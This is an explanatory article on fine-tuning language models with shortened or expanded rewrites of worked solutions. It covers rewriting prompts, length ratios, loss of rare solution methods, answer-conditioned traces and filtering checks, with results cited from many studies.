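# Training models on shortened and expanded rewrites of their own outputs, and the risk of a narrower distribution

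## What shortened and expanded training data is

Shortened and expanded training data consists of existing answers that a language model has rewritten to a different length. Someone takes a question with a worked solution, prompts a model to rewrite the solution in fewer words or many more, checks that the result is unchanged, and trains a model on the new text. The material can be school arithmetic, a proof, a bug fix or a web page. The original output is the solution before rewriting, whether a person or a model wrote it. The rewrite is a shortened or expanded version, and the length ratio is its length divided by the length of the original.

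### One solution in three versions

GSM8K is a widely used collection of 8,792 grade-school math word problems. In one of them, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sells in all. Here are three solutions, with each number counted as a word.

| Version | Text | Words | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | Half of 48 is 24, so Natalia sold 24 clips in May. Adding April's 48 clips and May's 24 gives 72 clips in all. | 24 | 1 |
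| Shortened version | May: half of 48 is 24. Total: 48 plus 24 is 72. | 12 | 0.5 |
| Expanded version | The key words in the question are "half as many" and "altogether". "Half as many" means that we divide April's number by 2, and "altogether" means that we add the two months. Reading the question again, Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. For May we therefore compute 48 divided by 2, which is 24 clips. So far we have 48 clips for April and 24 for May. Adding them, 48 plus 24 is 72. As a check, 72 minus 24 is 48, which matches April. Natalia sold 72 clips altogether. | 96 | 4 |

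The expanded version contains nothing false and, for a competent reader, nothing new.

A ratio near 0.5 is realistic. In *C3oT*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to shorten the GSM8K training solutions from an average of 124 tokens to 56, a ratio of 0.45. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write.) The solutions in MathQA, another maths collection, had less to cut and went from 91 tokens to 63, a ratio of 0.69. Shortening further soon damages the solutions. When the researchers asked for the Natalia solution at a ratio of 0.3, the working lost the total of 72, and at 0.1 only "Half. Add" remained.

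### How a model learns from such text

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer y is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

To produce an answer, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. This process is called sampling, and it lets a model answer the same question in many ways. Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, sampled 16 solutions for each GSM8K training question and found that their lengths varied widely. DeepSeekMath-7B wrote the shortest solutions on average of their five main models, yet 8.37% of the time it reached the right answer in less than half its own average length.

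A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the series of steps a model writes before its final answer. The traces in the Natalia table are a line or a paragraph long, but those of recent reasoning models are often tens of thousands of tokens long.

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on questions x paired with target answers y. Each update adjusts the model's parameters to make the target text more probable. Formally, the trainer maximises the sum of log p(y | x) over the dataset. The method reinforces good and bad features of a target alike, so fine-tuning on the 12-word solution makes its arithmetic, its clipped style and any mistakes in it more likely. A preference pair contains two answers to the same question, with one marked as better. Trainers can push the model directly toward the marked answer, or first use many such pairs to train a reward model, whose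 scores then guide the training of another model.

The rewriter is the model that shortens or expands the originals, and the student is the model that trains on the result. Kang, Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 as the rewriter, human-written solutions as the originals and Meta's Llama 2 models as students. In *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the student writes the originals. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, solves each problem, and the larger Qwen3-8B shortens the trace. On 100 test questions, the length ratio was 0.07 when Qwen3-8B shortened the traces and 0.125 when Qwen3-1.7B shortened its own with the same prompt.

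One model can also be both the rewriter and the student. In the simplest variant that Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) describe in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, a frozen copy of the student is given an expert's solution and writes a longer version of it. The student then trains on the longer version without being given the expert's solution.

### Why people make it

Developers shorten outputs mostly to save money and reduce waiting time. Every output token takes another pass through the network, so cost and delay grow roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Small models, which companies often choose because they are cheap to run, tend to be the wordiest. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used about 23% fewer tokens than Qwen3-1.7B on the same problems.

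An expanded rewrite includes steps that the original solution leaves out. Experts write for readers who can fill gaps. An expert may write "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" and omit the calculation, and one geometry solution that Mendes and colleagues reproduce takes for granted that a certain angle is acute. Fine-tuning a model on such solutions unchanged makes its reasoning markedly worse. Mendes and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing steps and partly to the absence of the backtracking and self-correction that some models use. A single expert solution to a very hard problem can cost $1,000 or more, so it matters to get the most from each one. However, a rewriter that can see the result sometimes distorts the derivation to reach it.

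Versions of different lengths can also teach or test a preference about length. The 12-word and 96-word Natalia solutions use the same steps to reach the same answer. If a reward model scores the long one higher, it is rewarding length or the appearance of care, because little else differs. Real training pairs usually differ in more than length. *Refine After Generation* (2026), on automated bug fixing, uses 2,958 examples to train a model to turn an inflated or sampled code change into the reference fix. It adds 822 preference pairs that mark the reference fix as better than a change sampled from the fine-tuned model. A sampled change may be wrong as well as long, so these pairs do not isolate length.

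### Origins

Work on shortened training data began with prompts, when *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation. The researchers put fourteen exemplary conversations in a model's prompt, then trained the model to give the same token probabilities without them. Snell, Klein and Zhong extended this to reasoning in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). They had a model do 8-digit addition with written working, then trained it to produce only the final answer, so the length ratio for the reasoning trace was zero. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) adapted the method so that the student model trains on its own outputs.

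Early work on reasoning length also changed prompts rather than training data. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 lengthen the worked examples inside prompts and found that accuracy rose even though the examples held no new information. The glosses, the rereading, the interim summary and the check in the 96-word Natalia solution all come from their list of expansion devices. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy first rises with trace length and then falls, so their broad conclusion that longer is better no longer holds. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several traces for the same question and found that on maths benchmarks the shortest beat a random one by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points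 on average, depending on the model. Because the traces answered the same question, difficulty could not explain the gap.

### Rewriting, selecting and generating

Rewriting differs from selection and generation, two other ways of getting training text out of a model that people often confuse with it. A rewriter starts from one particular answer and must preserve its content. In selection, a program samples many answers and keeps some of them unchanged. Munkhbat and colleagues, for example, keep the shortest correct solution to each question, so every text they keep is one the sampled model could already produce. In generation, the model makes up a problem, a solution or a whole textbook chapter from a topic or a few keywords, with no earlier answer to preserve. In the Natalia example, rewriting shortens the 24-word answer to 12 words, selection samples sixteen solutions and keeps the shortest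 that ends in 72, and generation produces a different word problem about halves.

Rephrased text and newly generated text gave different results in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), which trained more than 1,000 models from scratch on natural web text, rephrased web pages, textbook chapters that a model had written from web-derived prompts, and mixtures of these. Models learned no faster from rephrased pages alone than from web text. But at larger data budgets, models trained on one part rephrased to two parts natural text reached the same loss (the standard measure of prediction error) 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on the generated textbooks worked notably worse than training on web text, and mixtures containing them showed patterns predicted by theories of model collapse, the progressive damage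 from training on generated data. All the synthetic text came from one 7-billion-parameter model, and the largest model trained had 3 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to today's largest systems.

Rephrasing training text on a large scale is now routine. The recipe tested in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) produced a dataset of 486 billion tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025), written by a company that sells data curation, lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using rephrased text or benefiting from it.

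In practice, rewriting overlaps with selecting and generating traces. The training recipe in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) both selects concise traces and reformats existing ones. Expansion is partly generation, because the rewriter has to supply any step the expert left out. Shortening stays closer to its source, at least when the prompt forbids new information, as it does in Yang and colleagues' work. They compared each shortened trace with its original using sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, and found a similarity of 0.81, against 0.17 for a trace from another question. This shows that the rewrites are still about the same problem, but it is weaker evidence that they keep the original solution method, because a different solution to the same problem might also have scored high.

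### What a student can gain and lose

Some losses can't be seen in any single rewrite. Suppose a reference set holds 100 correct solutions to the Natalia problem. Ninety halve 48 and add, eight multiply 48 by 1.5, and two reason that April is two lots of 24 and May one more, so the total is three lots of 24. Those two solutions are the tail, the rare cases of the distribution. If 20 solutions are drawn at random, with replacement, as training data, the chance that none uses the three-lots method is 0.98²⁰, about 67%. In that case, nothing in the data would lead a student model that fits it closely to give the method any probability. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest version of this, with a yes/no outcome. If "yes" has a small probability p and the dataset has no more than about 1/p entries, the dataset has a substantial chance of containing no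 "yes". If it contains none, the best-fitting model gives "yes" a probability of zero.

Coverage is how much of the range of problems, methods and wordings in the reference data still has a realistic chance of appearing. Chen and colleagues measure it with

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ],

where π is the reference distribution, π̂ is the student, and the answer y comes from the reference. The formula gives the share of reference answers that the student makes at least N times less likely, so a low value is good. Treat each Natalia method as one answer, and let the student use the three-lots method 0.1% of the time instead of 2%. It has become 20 times rarer. With N = 10 it counts as missing and the measure is 0.02; with N = 50 it still counts as covered. N corresponds to the number of attempts that one can afford to sample. A loss of coverage is narrowing, and average accuracy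 can miss it entirely, since the student still answers 72.

What the student can gain is harder to pin down. A rewriter makes no new observation of the world: it has only the original output, the prompt and whatever its own training left in it. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, work out the consequence for a model that trains on nothing but its own output. Let X be the truth about the task, Z_t the model after t rounds, and I the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The data processing inequality then gives

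I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t),

so the model's information about the task can stay level or fall, but never rise. An outside signal S lifts the ceiling to I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t). An answer check is such a signal: someone knows that the total is 72 and throws away every rewrite that ends elsewhere. A fixed rewriter that knows more than the student is another.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this kind of accounting assumes a learner with unlimited computing power that can already work out everything a text implies. Their standard counterexample is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play its games at a superhuman level from the rules, without human data. They define epiplexity as the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data, and show that computation alone can increase it. If they are right, an expanded version can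 help a student even when it adds nothing that the original did not imply, because the rewriter has already done some of the inference. The expanded version may still not help, because epiplexity measures how much structure a model takes in, which Finzi and colleagues say explicitly does not guarantee better results on a given task.

Much of the benefit of shortening requires no new information. DeepSeekMath could already solve some problems in half its usual length, and training can make the shorter solution the usual one. But probabilities sum to one, so making the 12-word solution more likely reduces the total probability of the other solutions, and the three-lots method had a probability of only 2% before training.

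## Writing the prompts that shorten or expand a solution

The writer of a rewriting prompt must decide what the rewriter sees, what it must keep, how long the result should be, and whether to send the whole solution or one piece at a time. Published prompts differ on all four, and some of these differences clearly affect the student models.

### What the rewriter sees

Kang and colleagues give GPT-4 the question, the original output and the final answer. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Long to Lean*, use almost the same prompt. The question helps the rewriter identify the important details, and the answer sets the result that the working must reach. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning*, include the question and the trace but no separate answer. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Compress*, send only an excerpt from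 a trace. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, send only the solution, because they just need a wordier version of it to test reward models.

| Prompt | Rewriter sees | What it must do | Target length | Text per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, shortening | Question, solution, answer | Keep only key information, add nothing | "as short as possible" | Whole solution |
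| Kang and colleagues, word limit | Question, solution, answer | Keep key information, add nothing | A stated number of words | Whole solution |
| Yan and colleagues | Question, solution, answer | Keep key information, add nothing | None | Whole solution, several rounds |
| Yu and colleagues | Question, trace | Keep the steps, checks and alternative attempts | None | Whole trace |
| Wang and colleagues | One excerpt | Keep every step, even mistaken ones | None | A paragraph or so |
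| Kang and colleagues, expansion | Question, solution, answer | Remove nothing, apply five strategies | None | Whole solution |
| Fein and colleagues | Solution | Add explanation and context, keep the answer | "at least 2–3 times longer" | Whole solution |
| Mendes and colleagues | Problem, expert solution | Use the expert's method, derive every result afresh | None | Whole solution |

An answer without the reasoning behind it is a poor basis for a rewrite. Yu and colleagues gave a model the answer, had it solve the question again, and used the new reasoning as the shortened version. A student trained on this data scored 43.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, while a student trained on rewrites of the actual traces scored 61.1%. On competition maths, the first student's responses were also longer than those of a student trained on the long originals alone.

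Mendes and colleagues use the same weakness deliberately. They prompt a model with only the final answer and a list of intermediate numbers, because this makes it jump from one number to the next without deriving anything. They train the student to avoid that behaviour.

### What it must keep

Kang and colleagues ask GPT-4 to shorten a solution to the "key information needed to solve the question" and to add nothing new. GPT-4 tends to keep the results and drop the operations. In one GSM8K problem, James makes DVDs for $6 each and sells them for 2.5 times as much. The original solution multiplies 6 by 2.5 to get 15, then subtracts 6 to get 9. GPT-4's version states that he sells each DVD for $15 at a profit of $9. A reader can reconstruct the multiplication, but a student model that imitates this text has to get from 6 to 15 without writing out the step.

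Yu and colleagues tell the rewriter to maintain the "original structure and steps". Their prompt asks it to keep the logical flow, including the checks, preserve the step-by-step format, remove redundant tokens, and leave room for attempts at different approaches. They compared this prompt with Kang and colleagues' "as short as possible" prompt on 1,000 traces by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rewrote the traces with each prompt, and each student trained on a mixture of originals and shortened versions. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the student scored 94.6% with the structure-preserving prompt and 85.4% with the other. On the 30 harder problems of AIME24, a high-school competition, the scores were 60% and 33.3%. The better student also wrote nearly seven times as much on AIME24, so its higher accuracy there came with much less shortening.

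Even the structure-preserving prompt changed the wording of the traces. "Wait", which usually marks a second thought in DeepSeek-R1's traces, was no longer among the most common words. Wang and colleagues tell the rewriter in their prompt to keep all reflection and checking, especially steps that contain "wait" or "hmm", and "even steps making mistakes".

### Setting a target length

With the instruction "as short as possible", the amount cut varies with the wordiness of the original. GPT-4 reached a length ratio of 0.42 on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with wordy explanations, but cut far less from the terser MathQA. A word limit based on one ratio for a whole dataset doesn't adjust in this way, so it cuts too deeply into solutions that were already short. At a ratio of 0.3, the Natalia solution, which has only two calculations, had already lost its total, while a longer GSM8K solution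 about Tara, who sells books to buy a clarinet, still ended with "totaling 25 books sold".

Models also follow length instructions unevenly. *Cmprsr* (Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models at shortening prompts and found large differences in how closely they kept to the requested ratio. A coarse request still moves the length in the right direction. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025), asking for three, six or nine sentences changed the length of document summaries without changing accuracy on questions about the documents.

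An earlier finding showed that when a prompt sets too small a token budget for a model's reasoning, the output can get longer again. Yan and colleagues therefore set no budget. They repeat a mild instruction to simplify, feeding each shortened version back in, until a round produces a longer text than the one before. They then keep the previous version. In one example, which asks for the sum of the solutions of x² − 5x + 5 = 9, GPT-4o-mini's solution shrank for about four rounds and then stayed the same until the eighth, when the model put back algebra it had cut earlier and the process stopped.

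Most of the shortening happens in the first few rounds. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini reached a ratio of 0.50 after two rounds and 0.46 after five. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) reports the same pattern for repeated shortening of prompts, with steep gains in the first few steps and a plateau after that.

### Why very long traces need a different approach

Some reasoning traces don't fit in the rewriter's context window, and Yu and colleagues lost 16 of their 1,000 this way. The larger problem is that a model given a very long text and told to keep the key information tends to summarize it. Wang and colleagues used Kang and colleagues' prompt to have Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrite 3,620 long traces, and only 442 of the rewrites (12%) still reached the original answer. They attribute this to the length of the input, which makes it hard for the model to follow the instructions and preserve critical details.

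R1-Compress instead shortens a trace piece by piece. A program first splits the trace at blank lines, but only once a piece has reached a minimum length, for example 50 words, so each piece is usually a paragraph or a small step of the argument. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then writes eight shortened candidates for each piece. The prompt includes a note that the excerpt is incomplete and an instruction not to continue the reasoning.

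Because the model rewrites each piece separately, the candidates may not fit together. A search joins them from left to right. At each position the program discards a fixed share of the longest candidates. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, then calculates how probable each remaining candidate is as a continuation of the text chosen so far, and the program keeps the most probable one:

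c*ᵢ = argmax π(c | x, c*₁, …, c*ᵢ₋₁),

where x is the problem, c ranges over the remaining candidates for piece i, and π is the second model's probability. The search is greedy, which means that it never goes back to revise an earlier choice.

Wang and colleagues began with 5,000 traces. They dropped those with more than 30 pieces, those whose answer had changed or was missing, and those with extreme length ratios, which left 2,513 for training. The student models were Qwen2.5-Instruct with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their results on MATH500 follow.

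| Training data | Accuracy, 14B | Tokens per response, 14B | Accuracy, 32B | Tokens per response, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 88.0% | 3,781 | 93.0% | 3,147 |
| Whole trace shortened in one call | 65.8% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Pieces, candidate chosen at random | 81.2% | 3,880 | 89.8% | 2,899 |
| Pieces, candidate chosen by search | 84.8% | 3,369 | 92.4% | 2,661 |

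The 14B model scored 79.8% before this training, so training on the data from whole-trace shortening made it worse. That comparison may exaggerate the effect of the method, because the whole-trace student had at most 442 training examples if Wang and colleagues filtered both datasets for matching answers. The comparison with random candidates is cleaner and shows that selection matters. With random candidates, the 14B student's responses were slightly longer than those of the student trained on the originals.

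The reductions in length are modest. The 32B student's responses have a length ratio of 0.85 on MATH500. The "about 20%" reduction in Wang and colleagues' summary counts only correct responses. On GPQA-Diamond, the same student used 14% fewer tokens and lost two percentage points of accuracy. On AIME24, its accuracy fell from 50.7% to 43.3%, and it used slightly more tokens than the student trained on the originals.

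Rewriting a trace whole, instead of in pieces, can also work. Yu and colleagues trained a strong student this way, but that student also trained on the original traces. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the shortened versions alone, it scored 82.6% on MATH500, about ten points below the R1-Compress student built on the same model. The datasets differ in size and content, though, and Yu and colleagues also shortened far more. Their average text lengths imply that shortened examples were about a sixth as long as the originals, whereas the excerpts Wang and colleagues print mostly keep around two-thirds of their characters.

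### Filler and missing steps

Expansion prompts can produce two quite different kinds of text. Suppose the original output for the earlier equation, x² − 5x + 5 = 9, is "x² − 5x − 4 = 0, so the solutions add up to 5."

The original solution doesn't explain why the sum is 5, and a useful expansion adds the reason. If the solutions are r and s, the left side equals (x − r)(x − s), which multiplies out to x² − (r + s)x + rs. Comparing this with x² − 5x − 4 gives r + s = 5. An expansion made of filler might instead explain what "add up" means, repeat the equation, announce that the next task is to find the sum, and confirm that 5 is a reasonable number. It would be several times as long as the original, and possibly longer than the useful expansion, but it wouldn't help anyone who couldn't follow the original.

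Kang and colleagues mostly ask for filler in their expansion prompt. They list five strategies taken from Jin and colleagues: interpret important words, reread the question, summarise the current state, verify the answer, and write equations for calculations. Only the last two can add mathematical content, and they add little if the original already shows its calculations. Fein and colleagues want filler because they are testing reward models, and their verbose prompt includes requests for "more explanation" and "additional context". With this prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct expanded correct GSM8K answers from an average of 171 words to 477, a ratio of 2.8, which is within the requested range.

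Mendes and colleagues get the rewriter to fill in missing steps by wording its task as solving the problem. The rewriter can consult the expert's solution for guidance but must write as if "solving it for the first time". It must show "everything from scratch", without taking shortcuts or using any intermediate result as given. They set no minimum length and tell the model not to worry about writing too much. The expanded versions were on average four times as long as the expert solutions.

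The wording is only part of the explanation, because the solutions being rewritten also differed. GSM8K solutions have few gaps, so a rewriter that has to triple their length can do little except pad. Competition solutions leave out a lot. A minimum length is therefore a poor way to ask for missing steps, because it forces padding when a solution is already complete and can let the rewriter stop too early when the gaps are large.

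### Does the rewriter have to be strong?

Kang and colleagues' 2024 comparison is now mainly of historical interest. They gave the same shortening prompt to GPT-4 and to Llama 2 models, then trained Llama 2 students on each set of rewrites together with the originals. The 7B student scored 36.9% on GSM8K with GPT-4's rewrites and 36.1% with Llama-2-7B's, and the 13B student scored 47.1% with GPT-4's and 46.5% with Llama-2-13B's. Students trained with GPT-4's rewrites wrote solutions about 43% as long as those of students trained only on the originals, compared with about 58% for Llama 2's rewrites. The weaker rewriters kept the content easily but had difficulty cutting the text. On the DVD problem, for example, Llama-2-13B did little more than delete the calculator annotations that GSM8K puts in its solutions.

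In 2025, Yan and colleagues compared five OpenAI models as rewriters on GSM8K. The table shows the results after two rounds of shortening. The fifth column is the product of the third and fourth.

| Rewriter | Rewriter's own accuracy | Starting length in tokens | Length ratio | Shortened length, about | Llama-3.1-8B student | Qwen2.5-7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.0% | 147 | 0.33 | 48 | 50.9% | 62.4% |
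| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.9% | 190 | 0.28 | 53 | 71.3% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 90.5% | 252 | 0.30 | 76 | 77.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 274 | 0.42 | 115 | 78.8% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.2% | 330 | 0.50 | 164 | 80.9% | 87.8% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that more capable rewriters tend to give better students, but the length of the shortened solutions explains their results at least as well. Both students improve steadily as the shortened solutions get longer, but not as the rewriter's own accuracy rises. GPT-4.1-mini solves more of the problems than GPT-4.1-nano but produces a worse student, probably because it leaves about a third less text. The starting solutions also differed in length, so the table can't separate the effect of the rewriter's skill from that of the amount of text left. A smaller student, Qwen2.5-3B, doesn't follow this pattern and did best with GPT-4.1-nano. Yan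 and colleagues suggest that a very strong rewriter may remove steps that a small student needs.

Evidence from shortening prompts and documents is mixed too. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* found that the size of the rewriting model affected quality more than the requested length did. In *Prompt Minimization*, however, Llama-3.1-8B shortened prompts more than the larger Qwen2.5-32B while preserving their meaning about equally well. Zakazov and colleagues rated GPT-4.1-mini the best of their 25 models before any special tuning, yet it is one of the two weakest choices in the table above. This is probably because a large model reading a shortened prompt can fill in the gaps, whereas a small student has to learn to write the shortened solution itself. Comparing candidate rewriters at the same output length would therefore be more informative than comparing their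 general benchmark scores.

### How a bad prompt shows in the output

Models can add new claims to a rewrite even when the prompt forbids them. In a GSM8K problem about tennis practice, the original solution works out how many balls Ralph misses. Llama-2-13B's shortened version adds that he hits 40 of the first 100 and 25 of the next 75. Both numbers are correct, but neither is in the original, and a model that calculates new numbers will sometimes get them wrong. Asking for "additional context" in the prompt explicitly encourages such additions.

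Dropped conditions are harder to notice because the final answer can still be right. One problem in Wang and colleagues' paper contains the logarithm of x³ + 2x + 1, which exists only where that expression is positive. The algebra gives x = −1 and x = 0, but only x = 0 makes the expression positive. If a rewriter deletes this check as redundant, the solution no longer shows why −1 is excluded, and a student can learn to skip the check.

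A word limit that is too tight makes the solution ungrammatical, and an even tighter one removes necessary content. At a ratio of 0.2, the Natalia solution was "Sold 48, then 24." At 0.1, the Tara solution still listed two sales of books and a loss of money, but no longer gave the total, which is the answer to the question.

The typical fault in expanded solutions is repetition. One GSM8K problem asks how many plates a host needs for a three-course party. In GPT-4's expanded solution, each of the three calculations ends with a sentence beginning "This is reasonable as", and a fourth such remark ends the solution. The prompt had asked for self-verification, but these sentences only restate the calculation and would sound just as convincing after a wrong number.

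Expansions that fill in missing steps have their own faults. Mendes and colleagues found that reasoning models often mentioned the reference solution despite instructions never to do so, and that they corrected themselves less often than usual. Some derivations were forced, including one in which the model ignored the irrational part of a result to reach the known answer.

Better prompt wording did not stop the citations, so Mendes and colleagues changed how the text is generated. The student, which does not see the solution, proposes each token. A frozen copy that does see the solution accepts the token if it assigns that token a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise replaces it with its own. When they raised the threshold to 0.99 or more, the copy wrote most of the text and the citations returned.

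## Checking and filtering the rewritten versions

A rewriting run can produce thousands of versions, too many for anyone to read. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least time and compute, then run the more demanding ones only on the versions that pass.

| Check | Finds | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Final answer, or unit tests for code | Rewrites with a different result or none | Broken reasoning before a correct result | Almost nothing, given a verified answer or tests |
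| 2. Length ratio within bounds | Untouched copies, stubs, runaway repetition | Any fault in a text of normal length | Almost nothing |
| 3. No claim absent from the original | Invented numbers, facts and conditions | Content that the rewriter deleted | A script for numbers, a model call for the rest |
| 4. Each step follows from the last | Gaps and circular arguments | Gaps that the judging model fills in unawares | One or more model calls per rewrite |
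| 5. No duplicates | Repeated examples, copies of test problems | The same solution in different words | Little for wording, more for meaning |
| 6. Human reading of a sample | Faults that nobody wrote a check for | Rare faults | Minutes per example |

### Why a correct answer is weak evidence

If a model solves a problem without being given the answer, a correct result is fair evidence that its reasoning is sound. A rewriter usually has the answer, because the prompt or the original output contains it, so it can copy the answer even when its reasoning is wrong. Checking the answer can therefore miss bad rewrites, though the ones it rejects are almost always bad.

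Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how much harm such data can do. Qwen3-8B solved 935 maths problems twice, once from the problem alone and once with the answer in the prompt and a request for reasoning that reaches it. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. The student trained on traces written without the answer scored 95.1% on MATH500, about the same as before training, while the student trained on traces written with it scored 78.9%. On 60 AIME problems, they scored 71.7% and 44.4%. A student trained on traces from the first set, cut to the length of those in the second, still scored 95.0% on MATH500, so length did not cause the gap. In programming, where solutions had to pass tests, the gap was about nine points.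 There was no clear gap on multiple-choice questions, which need little derivation.

Qwen3-8B wrote these traces from scratch, so the experiment resembles expansion more than shortening. A shortened version starts from an existing derivation, and its more likely fault is a missing step.

Traces that stated the answer within their first fifth caused most of the harm. Over three training runs, students trained only on those traces averaged 67% on MATH500, compared with 85% for students trained on the rest. Searching the start of each trace for the answer is therefore an easy extra filter, but much of the harm remains. Changing the prompt worked better. When Lee and colleagues told the model to derive the result before stating the answer, the student scored 90.7%.

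Telling the model to hide the answer is less helpful. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tried this on chat requests with known responses. They measured how much the visible response steered each token of the trace:

A = average over t of [ H(r_t | Q, r_<t) − H(r_t | Q, R, r_<t) ],

where Q is the request, R the response, r_t the next token of the trace, r_<t the trace so far, and H the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. A large value means that seeing the response made the next token much easier to predict. On their normalised scale, the instruction to hide the response reduced the overlap in wording from 41.9 to 40.2 but raised this dependence from 47.5 to 52.5. Someone who only searched for leaked words would have seen an improvement.

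### Tests with the answer hidden

A stronger test removes the answer from the rewrite and has a second model finish from the remaining steps. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, use a version of this test to find which steps of a trace matter, but the model that wrote the trace also finishes it. They sample five answers and require at least four to be correct. Before that, they check that the model fails at least four times out of five without any reasoning, because otherwise a pass wouldn't show that the steps helped. They also delete every step that gives away the answer by itself, because a step such as "The answer is −21" would pass the test alone.

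Even with these precautions, the test is lenient. The smallest set of steps that passed contained on average 18% to 31% of the steps the model had needed to reach the answer, depending on the model and dataset. A rewrite could therefore pass after losing more than half its steps, including steps that a small student needs.

In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 1,000 traces from which they had pruned repeated checking. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered each question eight times from each version of its trace. It was right 98.95% of the time with the full traces, 93.70% with the pruned ones, and 73.60% with traces cut to the same length as the pruned ones without regard to content. Pruning worked better than blind cutting, but it still removed something useful from some traces.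 The score with full traces is probably so close to 100% because those traces presumably state the answer, and some pruned traces may state it too.

Instead of sampling answers, Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ConMax*, calculate how probable the known answer is after the shortened trace:

S = (1/|y|) Σ log p(y_i | x, ẑ, y_<i),

where x is the question, ẑ the shortened trace, y the answer, |y| its length in tokens, and p the probability under a frozen second model. This takes a single pass through that model. They use the score to train a rewriter, together with another score for how natural the trace itself looks. Students trained on this rewriter's output averaged 53.5% on five benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, against 54.2% with the original traces and 38.1% with traces from a rewriter that had only a prompt. The prompted rewriter had cut much more, however, and its students' responses were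 about a fifth as long as those of the trained rewriter's students. The formula also rewards a trace for stating the answer outright, so it needs the same deletions as the sampling test.

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to hide the answer from the model that writes the shorter text. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) has the model continue a fixed partial solution several times, then selects the shortest continuation that reaches the right answer and uses it only if it is shorter than the original. If no continuation is correct, the method discards that partial solution. Because the model never saw the answer, a correct final answer is again reasonable evidence that the reasoning is sound.

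### Length, claims and steps

Bounds on the length ratio are easy to apply but can remove the wrong examples. If the original is terse, a good shortened version may have a ratio near 1 and be rejected. The bounds can vary from problem to problem, as can the degree of shortening. Limits on total length can also remove a disproportionate share of hard problems, which tend to produce the very long traces. Wang and colleagues lost about 1,200 of their 5,000 traces to the 30-piece limit alone.

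A script can catch some invented claims by listing every number in the rewrite that does not appear in the original. It would have flagged the 40 and 25 tennis balls that Llama-2-13B added to Ralph's problem. Invented claims without numbers need a model as judge. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score how faithfully each paraphrase kept the meaning of a sentence, from 0 to 1, and discarded everything at or below 0.95. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, then rejected about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. That figure is a useful estimate of how many bad paraphrases one judge accepts, but the two judges may miss the same errors, and nobody compared their verdicts with human ones. Single sentences are also easier to compare than long solutions.

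For a shortened version, the judge also has to check the original against the rewrite to find conditions that the rewriter dropped, such as the requirement that x³ + 2x + 1 be positive. An expanded version is meant to add steps, so instead of forbidding new claims, the judge has to check whether each addition follows from the problem and the steps before it.

To check whether a rewrite stands on its own, the judge should see only the question and the rewrite. Peng and colleagues gave two judges 500 traces per method in this way. Traces written with the response visible averaged 4.4 for standing on their own from Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.6 from GPT-5.4. Both judges ranked the four methods in the same order, so comparing two sets of rewrites with one judge seems safer than setting one pass mark for every judge.

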